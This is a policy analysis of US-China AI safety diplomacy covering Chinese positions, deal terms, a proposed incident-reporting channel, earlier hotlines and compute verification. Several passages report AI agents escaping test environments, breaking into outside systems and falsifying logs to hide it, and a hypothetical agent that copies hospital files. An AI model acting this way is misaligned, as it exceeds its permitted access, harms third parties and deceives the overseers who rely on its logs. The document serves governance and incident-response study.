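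Other Chinese officials took a different view by the following autumn. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior official at the cyberspace regulator, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that break out of test environments and attack real systems. OpenAI's agents had done this in July, and in August Moonshot's Kimi K3 had bypassed a British testing environment. But when Chen Yixin listed six risks of AI that month, from political rumours to leaks of secrets, loss of control was not among the six headings HK01 used for them. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* includes the view that Beijing had made AI safety a higher priority but had not yet made up its mind.

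The strongest Chinese proposals for stopping AI development have come from experts. In November 2025, a report for the World Internet Conference, an annual event organised by China's cyberspace regulator, recommended that governments agree on emergency procedures for halting risky experiments and withdrawing models. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the report. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed giving the State Council explicit power to suspend especially dangerous AI projects. The government has not adopted either proposal.

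### Demands that recur and demands that have changed

China called for human control in its 2021 military paper, the 2023 Initiative and Xi's speech. From the Initiative onwards, it has also asked for help for developing countries, respect for sovereignty, a leading role for the UN, and an end to restrictions on technology. China depends on foreign chips and wants allies among poorer states, so it has little reason to drop these demands. It has been much less specific about restraint. Neither the Action Plan nor Xi's speech contains a limit on training or an offer to let outsiders inspect Chinese developers.

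China's position has changed most on loss of control. TC260 first raised it in 2024 as a remote possibility. By the autumn of 2026, Xi had mentioned it in public, the foreign ministry was repeating it to reporters, and regulators were writing rules for agents. Since both the top leader and regulators are involved, the change is unlikely to be only diplomatic language, though China has so far responded with monitoring and technical safeguards for systems it still wants companies to build.

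Beijing has also changed how it builds institutions. The 2023 Initiative called for discussions within the UN on a new international body. In 2026 China founded WAICO outside the UN, with headquarters in Shanghai, while still promising to support the UN's work.

On open source, the Action Plan called for the open flow of "non-sensitive" technical resources, a small reservation that Xi did not repeat in July. By late October, however, China had introduced its own AI export controls, though AI Safety in China did not expect them to end the release of open-weight models.

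## How China's positions would shape the terms of a deal

China's published positions support several clauses that a deal with the United States might contain, suggest opposition to one, and don't mention others. Beijing might still accept a clause it hasn't mentioned. It may never have received a proposal, its ministries may disagree, or it may want something in return. Leaders may also agree to more than their governments have published. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, Xi's agreement with Biden on nuclear weapons came only after a year of difficult diplomacy.

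The right-hand column below is an estimate, since Beijing has not published its conditions.

| Clause | Published Chinese position | What Beijing would probably ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch decisions | Supports it | UN endorsement, perhaps a mutual promise not to use nuclear weapons first |
| Human control of other military decisions | Supports the principle, silent on the details | Narrow definitions |
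| Incident warnings | Supports them | Confidentiality and a say in what counts as an incident |
| Testing before release | Supports exchanges, silent on foreign testers | Recognition of Chinese tests abroad |
| Limits on open-weight models | Leans against them | Chips, or matching limits on closed American models |
| Caps or pauses on training | Silent | Terms that do not preserve the American lead |
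| Relief from export controls | Demands it | This is China's own main request |
| Inspections in China | Silent | Equal access to American sites |
| A role for the UN | Supports it | A reference to the UN in the text, or reports to it |

### Human control of military decisions

A clause keeping nuclear launches under human control would be the easiest to write, because Xi has already accepted the principle. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun (2026) suggests that the two governments take the principle to the UN and encourage Britain, France and Russia to adopt it. The two governments could perhaps later extend it to other strategic weapons. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic, and proposes instead that the two sides break nuclear operations into steps, identify the risks at each one, and agree on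 red lines.

In return for an AI agreement, Beijing might ask the United States to promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Qi Haotian recommends such promises in a chapter on military AI in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a collection from Tsinghua University (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). He argues that AI could help the stronger country find and destroy its rival's nuclear forces, so the weaker one might be tempted to fire before it lost them. No-first-use promises are meant to reduce that danger. China made one in 1964, but the United States never has. Qi's proposal is not an official condition, but Chinese diplomats could easily raise it.

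China's position on other military decisions is less clear. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention the pledge that Bessent described on television. It also omits the incident channel, which China had certainly agreed to, so leaving out the pledge does not amount to denying it.

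If the pledge became a written clause, Beijing would probably want narrow wording. Qi writes that neither country is willing to make concessions on military AI, and that Xi has repeatedly pressed his armed forces to adopt it faster. He also points out that armies are building AI into many stages of a decision, so a rule about who makes the final decision would leave most of AI's influence unrestricted.

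### Incident warnings and testing before release

China and the United States are closest on warnings and testing. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that published the collection, warns that governments may mistake a technical failure for a deliberate attack. She recommends better communication about major incidents and joint discussions on safety testing. Bessent's plans, as reported in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), are very similar.

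The two governments could still disagree about what counts as an incident. In September 2025 the Chinese standards body TC260 published emergency-response guidelines for AI service providers. According to a summary by AI Safety in China, the guidelines cover harmful content, data leaks and cyberattacks. Incidents are sorted into four levels of severity, the highest of which includes large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security, and companies are expected to notify regulators of significant ones. The guidelines do not cover loss of control. If China based its warnings on this list, it might warn American officials about political content but not about an AI agent that had escaped its operators' control.

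Beijing would also have reason to ask for confidentiality, because American officials could use a warning about a Chinese model to justify new restrictions on Chinese companies.

An exchange of testing methods would fit what Chinese regulators seem to be planning at home. In DigiChina's forum on Xi's July speech, *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer expected more testing of models before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish. Beijing would probably ask for mutual recognition of safety assessments, which it proposed in its 2025 Action Plan. Recognition would help Chinese companies sell abroad, but Washington would have to trust Chinese tests.

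### Open-weight models

A general limit on open-weight models would be hard to reconcile with Chinese policy, since Xi asked countries in July to encourage open source. According to Schaefer, China also has a strategic reason to oppose such a limit, because free models give it a rare chance to make other countries dependent on its technology.

But there are signs that Beijing might accept a limit on the most dangerous models. Chinese legal and industry experts acknowledged in the journal Science in 2025 that misuse of open-source models could create "extreme risks". They recommended "a more cautious approach" to frontier models, according to AI Safety in China. The experts included employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek, even though both companies publish open-weight models.

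China's new AI export controls are weaker evidence. Before Beijing introduced them, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies wrote in the DigiChina forum that discussion of such restrictions might reflect worry about unsafe models, or only about Chinese know-how leaking abroad. A rule that kept a model from foreigners but left it freely available in China would do little for safety.

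A limit on open-weight models would also burden China more than the United States, because the best American models are closed. Beijing would probably want chips in exchange, or a requirement that American companies restrict equally dangerous closed models. It might more readily accept a limit that applied only above an agreed level of danger, for example in biology or hacking, because most Chinese models could then stay open.

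### Caps and pauses on training

The main Chinese texts neither accept nor reject a cap on training. Among the official statements that MIRI has collected, the one closest to calling for a pause came from Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN. He told the Security Council in 2023 that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned that reckless competition between countries would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore, but neither he nor Zhang proposed a limit.

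Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University, partly explains this in the Tsinghua collection. He writes that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of artificial general intelligence, or AI that can learn and reason across many fields. They concentrate on spreading AI through industry and public services. That might mean a cap on the largest training runs would hurt China less than the United States. It might also make Chinese officials harder to persuade, because those who aren't planning for such systems have less reason to fear them.

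Much would depend on the level of the cap, because the United States has far more computing power. If only American companies could reach the cap today, it would limit them while Chinese companies caught up. That would benefit Beijing, so Washington would probably reject it. An immediate pause in both countries would preserve the American lead, at least for a while. Beijing could then reasonably ask for compensation, such as chips for running existing models, although many of the same chips can also train new ones.

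A proposed cap would face more open opposition in Washington. At Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

### Export controls and inspections

Chinese officials request relief from export controls more plainly than any other concession. At a meeting with American political representatives on 13 November, Wang Yi called for more cooperation on AI and, in the same point, opposed turning technology into a security issue, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026). MLex's *China white paper stresses AI cooperation, trade in global governance* (2026) reports that the June white paper likewise linked AI governance with trade, stable supply chains and developing countries' access to technology.

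Washington, by contrast, was tightening access to chips. On 16 November it restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

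China seems willing to take small steps without relief from the chip rules, since it agreed to the AI Dialogue and the incident channel without any. It would probably require relief before making larger concessions. China could also put pressure on Washington by restricting mineral exports. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported that China's suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November, and that the commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures over the chip rules. According to Ng, the wider trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Negotiators may therefore trade AI clauses for concessions on minerals or tariffs.

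The texts offer little evidence of China's position on inspections. Beijing's emphasis on sovereignty suggests reluctance to let foreigners into its data centres, and Sun expects nuclear secrecy to make mutual transparency difficult in the near term. But China has accepted international inspections of its chemical industry since it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, so sovereignty has not always prevented it from agreeing to intrusive checks. Beijing would almost certainly insist that inspectors enter American sites on the same terms, and it might prefer international inspectors to American ones.

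### UN rules and a two-power channel

China's promise that the UN will be the main channel for governing AI is in some tension with holding private talks with the United States. On 28 September a reporter asked Guo Jiakun whether the bilateral mechanism, which seemed closer to the American approach, marked a shift in China's position. In Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026), Guo repeated that the UN should be the main channel and said that China was also willing to talk to the United States. He called those talks an inherent part of the two countries' relationship.

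His answer suggests a division of labour, in which the UN would write rules for everyone while Beijing and Washington managed the dangers they pose to each other. A warning about an escaped agent would fit easily into the work left to the two countries. Wang Yi blurred this division in October when he said that they should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Wang may have meant that they should prepare proposals for the UN, but he didn't say so, and other governments could reasonably think he was proposing that the two powers draft rules for everyone else.

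Sun reconciles the two positions by having China and the United States first agree on a principle, then win over other nuclear powers, and then take it to the UN. He rejects the label "G2", meaning joint leadership of the world by two countries, and says that greater capabilities bring greater responsibilities. He also writes that no framework can work without both countries. That claim about effectiveness is reasonable, but it gives the two governments something close to the joint veto that critics of a G2 dislike.

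The arrangement also suits Beijing politically. A two-power dialogue gives China equal status with the United States, while China's support for the UN reassures developing countries that it isn't making decisions without consulting them. China could present WAICO in the same way. Before the organisation was founded, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told the UN that it could complement the UN's AI bodies.

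The United States would oppose a strong UN clause. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. A likely compromise is a bilateral text that mentions the UN's work without giving the UN any authority.

### How much the statements reveal about Chinese intentions

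MIRI reads the Chinese statements as evidence that China wants to coordinate on AI. Its memo shows officials of different ranks raising similar concerns over several years, from Zhang in 2023 to Xi in 2026, so the concern is unlikely to be just one speechwriter's wording. But the strongest warnings in the memo come from scientists who do not decide policy. Zeng Yi told the Security Council that AI might cause human extinction, and Andrew Yao, a leader of the Chinese testing network CnAISDA, has called for attention to existential risks. The officials mostly asked for frameworks and discussions, so the memo is better evidence that China would negotiate than that it would accept limits. Ding offered to work with all countries under the UN, which is weak support for a bilateral deal.

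The two governments could sign the same clause on "human control" and expect different things from it. American officials might have in mind an agent that resists shutdown, while Chinese officials might be thinking of a chatbot that undermines the party. Arcesati writes that "controllability" in Chinese policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay in the party's main theory journal, published the day before Xi's speech, seemed to her to favour a broad meaning that includes preserving human judgment and power.

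Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argues in the DigiChina forum that Beijing's approach to AI safety has undergone a real but modest shift. While Chinese models lagged, officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and thought regulating applications was enough. As those models approached the frontier, Beijing began to discuss their risks more prominently, partly because a country that wants to lead has to address other countries' fears. Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic.

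Schaefer puts more weight on competition. She calls WAICO a bid to rival the United States in global AI governance and a way to push developing countries towards Chinese technology. Zhao reported in June that the official position is that everyone may join. This is compatible with Schaefer's view, since new members could also become customers. But she also expects the safety language to lead to tighter regulation inside China.

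Sceptics think Beijing talks about safety mainly to win support abroad and loosen chip controls. At the Shanghai conference, Xi said that no single nation should dominate AI, according to Fortune (2026). One attendee, whom PBS named as Chen, took the speech as a signal that China would not let the United States monopolise the technology. After the Shenzhen meeting, Alicia García Herrero told NDTV that China needed to stop the "spiral of additional export controls" and that its officials had an incentive to stay on good terms with Trump. The sceptics' best evidence is that the texts are much clearer about chips than about Chinese restraint.

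China probably has mixed motives, since a government can fear an AI accident and still use that fear to bargain for chips. The sceptical view does not explain why China called for human control of weapons in 2021, before the broad American chip controls of October 2022. This timing is evidence only about China's military position, because TC260's warnings about loss of control came later. Chinese regulators have also been writing rules for AI agents that will cost Chinese companies money, which they seem unlikely to do just to impress foreigners.

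### Conduct that would tell the readings apart

China's behaviour after the chip rules of 16 November is weak evidence that it cares about more than chips. Beijing went ahead with the summit three days later and was still preparing another round of the AI Dialogue. It might otherwise have suspended the talks in protest. But China gives up little by meeting, and García Herrero's explanation, that Beijing wanted to keep Trump friendly, fits the facts just as well.

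Decisions about Chinese models would reveal more. If a regulator stopped a leading company from publishing a model's weights because tests showed that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, China would be giving up influence abroad for safety. That would be hard to explain if its concern were only for show. If regulators blocked models only for political content, that would support Arcesati's broader reading of what China means by control. She suggests watching whether Xi's speech leads to more technical safety research or only to tighter control of the industry.

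An early warning about a Chinese accident would be similarly persuasive. If Beijing told Washington about an escaped Chinese AI agent before journalists found out, it would be accepting embarrassment, and perhaps the risk of new sanctions, to prevent harm.

Lu's reading could be tested soon. If Beijing took these risks seriously because China was close to the frontier, its interest may fade if the gap with American models keeps widening, as some reports in November suggested. If Chinese officials have become convinced of the danger, they will probably keep raising it even if their companies fall behind. Schaefer would want to see a broader range of countries join WAICO. It would also matter whether the organisation spent its money on shared safety tests or on introducing members to Chinese suppliers.

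Lifting the export controls would test the sceptical view most directly, by showing whether China's interest in safety survived, but Washington is unlikely to take that risk. It could take a smaller step, for example by offering a revocable licence for a limited number of chips in return for a joint test of a Chinese and an American model. The sceptics' case would be stronger if Beijing asked for more chips and offered no test, while MIRI's would be stronger if Beijing agreed to the test and argued mainly about how to protect its companies' secrets.

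## How a channel for reporting AI incidents would work

The incident channel is the only part of what Trump and Xi agreed on AI in September 2026 that would give officials a new job. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that by mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff it, which events would call for a warning, or what the side receiving one should do. Before the summit, Treasury Secretary Bessent had come closest to defining which events would qualify when he proposed warnings about any situation that "rises up to a national security level from AI", according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). That wording leaves officials to decide what reaches that level.

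An example makes the gaps easier to see. Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, a program that works towards a goal over many steps without a person approving each one. The agent gets out of its test environment, enters the computers of a Chinese hospital group and copies files. This scenario is realistic. VOA reports that nearly 700 OpenAI agents took part in the July break-in at Hugging Face and tried to hide it by falsifying logs, and OpenAI has said that another of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service in June.

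### From the company to its own government

The company might not be the first to notice, because an agent that falsifies its logs also deceives its developer. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. In the example, the hospital's engineers could find the intruder first, see traffic from American servers and suspect American intelligence. Asia Society notes that the US government's close work with leading AI companies can already reinforce a belief in Beijing that those companies are becoming part of the American security state. The channel should therefore also let Chinese officials ask whether a break-in was an accident before they decide that it was an attack.

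Once a company knows about an incident, it has to tell its own government. Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents.

American rules are patchy. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to its emergency services office within 15 days, and to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents on California's list involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so developers might not have to report an agent that only copied a foreign hospital's files. California may pass reports to the federal government but doesn't have to. A similar New York law with a 72-hour deadline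 takes effect in January 2027.

China's rules set shorter deadlines, but they apply mainly to victims. Since November 2025, organisations that run computer networks in China have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, or within one hour if they operate critical infrastructure. The Chinese hospital would probably have to report the break-in. It is less clear whether a Chinese developer would have to report that its agent had broken into a hospital in Ohio, because the damage would be to somebody else's network abroad. TC260's emergency guidelines would not settle this, since they leave out loss of control. China's 2025 national emergency response plan does list AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a research preview from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS),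 an American think tank.

Companies have reasons to keep quiet even when the law requires them to report incidents, since a report can bring lawsuits, investigations and bad publicity. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) looked for solutions in nine safety-critical industries. It considers whether a regulator should receive the reports, and how to combine mandatory thresholds with voluntary channels and reports of near misses. In civil aviation, American pilots can report near misses confidentially to the space agency NASA, which cannot punish them. AI has no close equivalent. Leading developers share information about weaknesses and threats through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but the Forum takes no part in mandatory incident reporting, according to its slides on the website of NIST, the US standards agency.

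### What would count as an incident

An official now has to decide whether the break-in is serious enough to tell Beijing. Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on incidents that badly hurt people or the economy, for example if an AI system attacked a hospital's computers by accident and forced it to close. Elmgren and Koh would limit the channel to events that endanger life or property and need an urgent, large-scale response.

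The last two columns below estimate how each threshold would apply to two versions of the example.

| Proposal | What would trigger a warning | Agent copies files, hospital keeps running | Agent shuts the hospital down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triolo | Unauthorised access by an agent in either country | Yes | Yes |
| Chan | Serious physical or economic harm | Probably not | Yes |
| Elmgren and Koh | Danger to life or property that needs an urgent, large-scale response | Probably not | Probably |
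| Bessent | A situation at "national security level" | Unclear | Probably |

Chan's harm-based threshold would probably produce no warning in the case where Beijing was most likely to misunderstand. Spies copy files quietly and leave the victim's systems running, so the version of the example that does the least damage also looks most like espionage. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) argues that a government waiting for confirmed harm will miss events such as the theft of a model's weights, which hurts nobody on the day it happens but can't be undone. The paper also found that no operational criteria exist anywhere for deciding when a government should take an AI incident to other countries.

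Triolo's threshold, by contrast, could produce too many warnings. As companies deploy more agents, minor intrusions may become common, and officials who receive a warning every day will stop reading them. The governments could use two thresholds. They would send a warning at once if an agent got past the security of a hospital, power company, government office or army. They could report lesser intrusions in a monthly list, which would also give the people at each end something routine to discuss.

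Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She told VOA that if either kind of incident affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, both countries' leaders should hear of it quickly. Deliberate attacks are harder for a channel to cover. Both governments would want to know if a criminal group had used a model to attack power stations, but neither will report an operation by its own spies. Elmgren and Koh would deal with clearly hostile acts by states through other mechanisms. That is sensible once the facts are known, but in the first hours it may be unclear whether a state was responsible.

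According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two governments lack both shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond. They could work on this before building a channel by each marking which of ten past incidents they would have reported, then comparing answers.

### Which agencies would handle the warning

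Asia Society found an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments between officials who can test models and officials with power. That gap would make it harder to choose an agency, because the officials who understood the escaped agent might not be the ones allowed to call Beijing.

CAISI has the expertise, but it can't compel a company to hand over logs because its testing arrangements with developers are voluntary. Its political position is also weak. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations while the government implemented that month's executive order.

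Treasury has more influence than CAISI because Bessent has Trump's authority to lead the talks, but it has few AI staff. The State Department has diplomats and a bureau for arms control and escalation risks. The National Security Agency (NSA) comes closest to having both skill and influence, but it also breaks into foreign networks, so it is a poor choice to tell Beijing that a break-in was an accident. Asia Society does not expect the NSA to be a natural participant in the early talks.

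The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) requires security assessments from developers of large language models and works with the national computer emergency team, CNCERT/CC. The CAC's reports can also reach senior leaders quickly, because the party commission above it includes Cai Qi, who is in effect Xi's chief of staff. The industry ministry, MIIT, handles industrial policy and technical standards. The foreign ministry represents China abroad but lacks the rank and technical staff to direct the other agencies. CnAISDA tests no models itself, although several of its members do. One of these, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on a US trade blacklist, which would make it an awkward partner.

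Elmgren and Koh suggest pairing the State Department and CAISI with China's foreign ministry and the CAC, or having the CAC lead on the Chinese side. The other pairings below are inferences from what each agency does.

| Task | United States | China | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining what the agent did | CAISI | CAC, with help from CnAISDA members that test models | CAISI has no regulatory power, and CnAISDA is not an agency |
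| Sending formal messages | State Department | Foreign ministry | Neither regulates AI companies |
| Reaching the leaders | Treasury | Vice Premier He Lifeng's office | Trade disputes could interfere |
| Agreeing on technical standards | Commerce Department | MIIT | Commerce also enforces export controls |
| Investigating hostile hackers | NSA | Ministry of State Security | Each would suspect the other's motives |

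Another possible link is between Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, and Yin Hejun, China's science minister, who met at a G20 meeting before the September talks, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*. But neither man's office runs a 24-hour phone line.

Beijing may take longer to choose people than to choose agencies. Quartz (2026) reported that, before the September talks, a source expected China to spend a month consulting internally on which ministries' officials to send. That delay is normal for a meeting but would be too long during an incident, so both governments would need to name duty officers in advance and let them speak without asking permission each time. Triolo says the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies.

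The gap between expertise and authority should matter less for an incident channel than for joint testing, because reporting that a model has broken into a hospital's computers doesn't require judging its full abilities. The American end needs someone who can read the logs and someone authorised to report an incident, who could share an office. Elmgren and Koh suggest a centre with a director from the State Department and a deputy from CAISI.

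### Sending the warning and answering it

*Incident reporting*, a proposal for US–China terms, calls for a report that could fit on a page, covering the model, how it failed, whether the developer has contained the failure, the effects, and the next steps. Its deadline is 48 hours, which is too long for the worst cases. In AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), American and Chinese experts warn that leaders could have only minutes to decide whether an AI system's interference with a nuclear command network was an attack. The first message should probably go out within an hour, with details to follow, even if it says little more than "this may be ours, and we are trying to stop it".

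American officials would hesitate to share those details. If the agent got in through a software flaw that nobody knew about, a full explanation would give Chinese intelligence a way into every computer with the same flaw, including American ones. Chan suggests starting with technical information that isn't sensitive. The Americans could tell the hospital's engineers how to recognise and block the agent's traffic, and describe the flaw only after the software's maker had repaired it. Triolo expects the channel's survival in tense periods to depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

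The Americans might also decide to say nothing. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) describes the arrangement as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other, and notes that it has no enforcement or verification. A government that hid an accident would break no rule, but the other side might find out and treat the silence as proof of an attack.

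In Beijing, the duty officer has to pass the message to someone who can help the hospital, and then decide whether to believe it. American spies caught breaking into a Chinese network could blame a runaway agent. Chinese engineers could check some claims immediately. If the American company said it would switch the agent off at 14:00, they could watch whether the traffic stopped then. If it did, that would show that the caller had reached the people in control and that the intrusion was over, but it would not rule out deception, since spies can also stop on time.

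Beijing would then have to refrain from retaliating while the facts were being established, which no text yet requires of either side. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body to settle such matters in advance. It would agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, write the notification procedures, and review each incident afterwards. The review is easy to neglect, but the Chinese side would learn from it whether the first warning had been honest.

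### The record of earlier hotlines

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet diplomats in Washington gave their messages to a telegraph runner, according to Lawfare. The next year, the American and Soviet governments signed an agreement to set up a direct teletype link, which operators kept working by exchanging test messages around the clock. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked an American ship, President Lyndon Johnson used the link to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American aircraft were on their way to investigate. An AI channel would serve the same purpose, letting one government explain an alarming move before the other misreads it.

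| Line | Agreed or opened | Record |
|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet hotline | 1963 | Leaders used it in the 1967 war |
| US–Soviet Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | 1987 | Exchanged routine notices through bad periods |
| US–China presidential hotline | 1998 | Chinese side did not answer in 1999 or 2001 |
| US–China military maritime talks | 1998 | China cancelled them in 2022; they resumed in 2024 |
| US–China Defense Telephone Link | 2008 | China declined a call in the 2023 balloon crisis |

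The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers are the closest model for an AI incident channel. Washington and Moscow used them to send standard notices about missile launches and arms control inspections, and agreed in 2013 to use them for cyber incidents too. Because the messages were routine, nobody had to decide in a crisis whether talking would look weak. Russia said it would keep sending launch notices even after it suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023. Elmgren and Koh want to copy the centres for AI but make every notification voluntary. That would lose some of the centres' reliability, which came partly from the fact that the notices were legally required and failing to send one was a breach.

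American officials have had less success reaching Beijing in a crisis. Chinese leaders did not answer calls after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane near Hainan in 2001. In February 2023, hours after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his counterpart. China declined, and its defence ministry later said the Americans had not created the right atmosphere. Even when China is willing to talk, the Defense Telephone Link is slow because each call requires 48 hours' notice.

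The equipment worked in all three crises. Beijing treated a conversation as something to grant or withhold, and used silence to show anger. Elmgren and Koh would put the AI channel in civilian agencies, since military contacts are especially sensitive to political shocks. That may help a little, but the calls that went unanswered in 1999 and 2001 were on the presidents' line, not a military one. A civilian channel can lapse too. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi agreed to answer each other's requests about malicious cyber activity, with a hotline for requests that ran into problems, but the dialogue behind the agreement lapsed during Trump's first term.

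Godek and Elmgren are more hopeful about the maritime talks, in which officers from both armed forces discuss safety at sea. They argue that the US and China can sustain a dialogue if the meetings are regular, narrow in subject and useful to both sides. The talks resumed after China cancelled them over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, which supports this argument, but they were still suspended during the balloon crisis.

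Lawfare's alternative is for the two governments to agree explicitly to discuss AI incidents on their existing lines. That would be quicker to arrange, and in September they also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). But the lines lack staff who understand AI, and calls on them have gone unanswered before.

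A separate channel would be more likely to work if its staff used it every week for routine business. They could start with test messages and the monthly list of minor incidents. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) likewise argues that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before they need the channel. If either government stopped answering routine messages, the other would at least find out before an emergency, such as an AI agent out of control in a hospital.

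## How each side could check limits on AI development

Unlike an incident channel, a limit on AI development would need thorough checking. If one government secretly kept training larger models while the other held back, it might gain a lead that the other noticed too late.

### What would have to be checked

| What to check | What inspectors would need to find out | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Number and location of chips | Where physical objects are | Lowest, except for small hidden sites |
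| Size of training runs | How many operations went into one model | Moderate |
| What a data centre is used for | Which code, data and models its chips are running | High |
| Whether armed forces keep humans in their decisions | How officers and weapons behave in secret, perhaps during a war | Highest |

Chips are the easiest to check because they are physical objects that can be counted, and few companies make them. Counting them also shows how large a training run could be, since a given number of chips can only do so much work in a month. But several sites can share one run, so inspectors would have to know which computations belonged together. Finding out what a data centre is used for is harder still, because the same chips can run a chatbot, forecast the weather or help design a weapon. According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, the UN's Scientific Advisory Board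 would also want to verify that developers had done their safety tests properly. That is similarly difficult, because inspectors would need to know that the model tested was the one in use.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), by experts at Oxford and elsewhere, gives a similar ranking. It judges that governments can't yet verify rules on data centre computations but could after five years of serious effort. It rates the prospects for verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of such effort.

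*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), divides the verification of data centres into two tasks. Inspectors must check that declared computing was used as claimed, and that no large-scale computing went undeclared. The second task is harder because a government can't easily prove that it has no data centres beyond those it has shown inspectors.

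### Declarations and chip accounting

Each government would first declare its data centres, the chips in each and their owners. The other would compare the list with sales records, company accounts and its own intelligence. Inspectors would then follow every new chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a declared building. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) think this would work today because so few companies produce advanced chips and the memory they need. They also doubt that anyone could now build a secret factory for frontier AI chips. Beijing would still have to let inspectors follow the chips that China's own factories make.

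Chips already in use are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has matched only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to specific buildings, though it looked only for large sites. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it could attribute 1.12 million to China but not to a particular company.

A full declaration would reveal where each country keeps its computing power. Companies may not mind, but armed forces would if they depended on those chips in a war. Some of the records already exist. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates cloud companies' billing data as usable now, though those data don't cover companies that run their own chips.

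### Satellites and power meters

Analysts can recognise a large data centre from space mainly by its cooling equipment, and infrared images can show its heat. Governments can do this without each other's permission, and it reveals little that a rival with satellites doesn't already know. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that detection is reliable down to about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Below that, a data centre looks more like an ordinary building.

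Electricity meters can show how heavily a known site is being used. Ansari rates them as usable now for rough estimates, but power data alone isn't enough to distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and no published study gives a false-alarm rate for such a test. With cooperative cloud providers, software that also uses network and chip data has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators trying to disguise their work.

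### A training run of 10²⁶ operations

Suppose a treaty forbids training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more, and a developer wants to complete one in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second but achieves 40% of that in practice.

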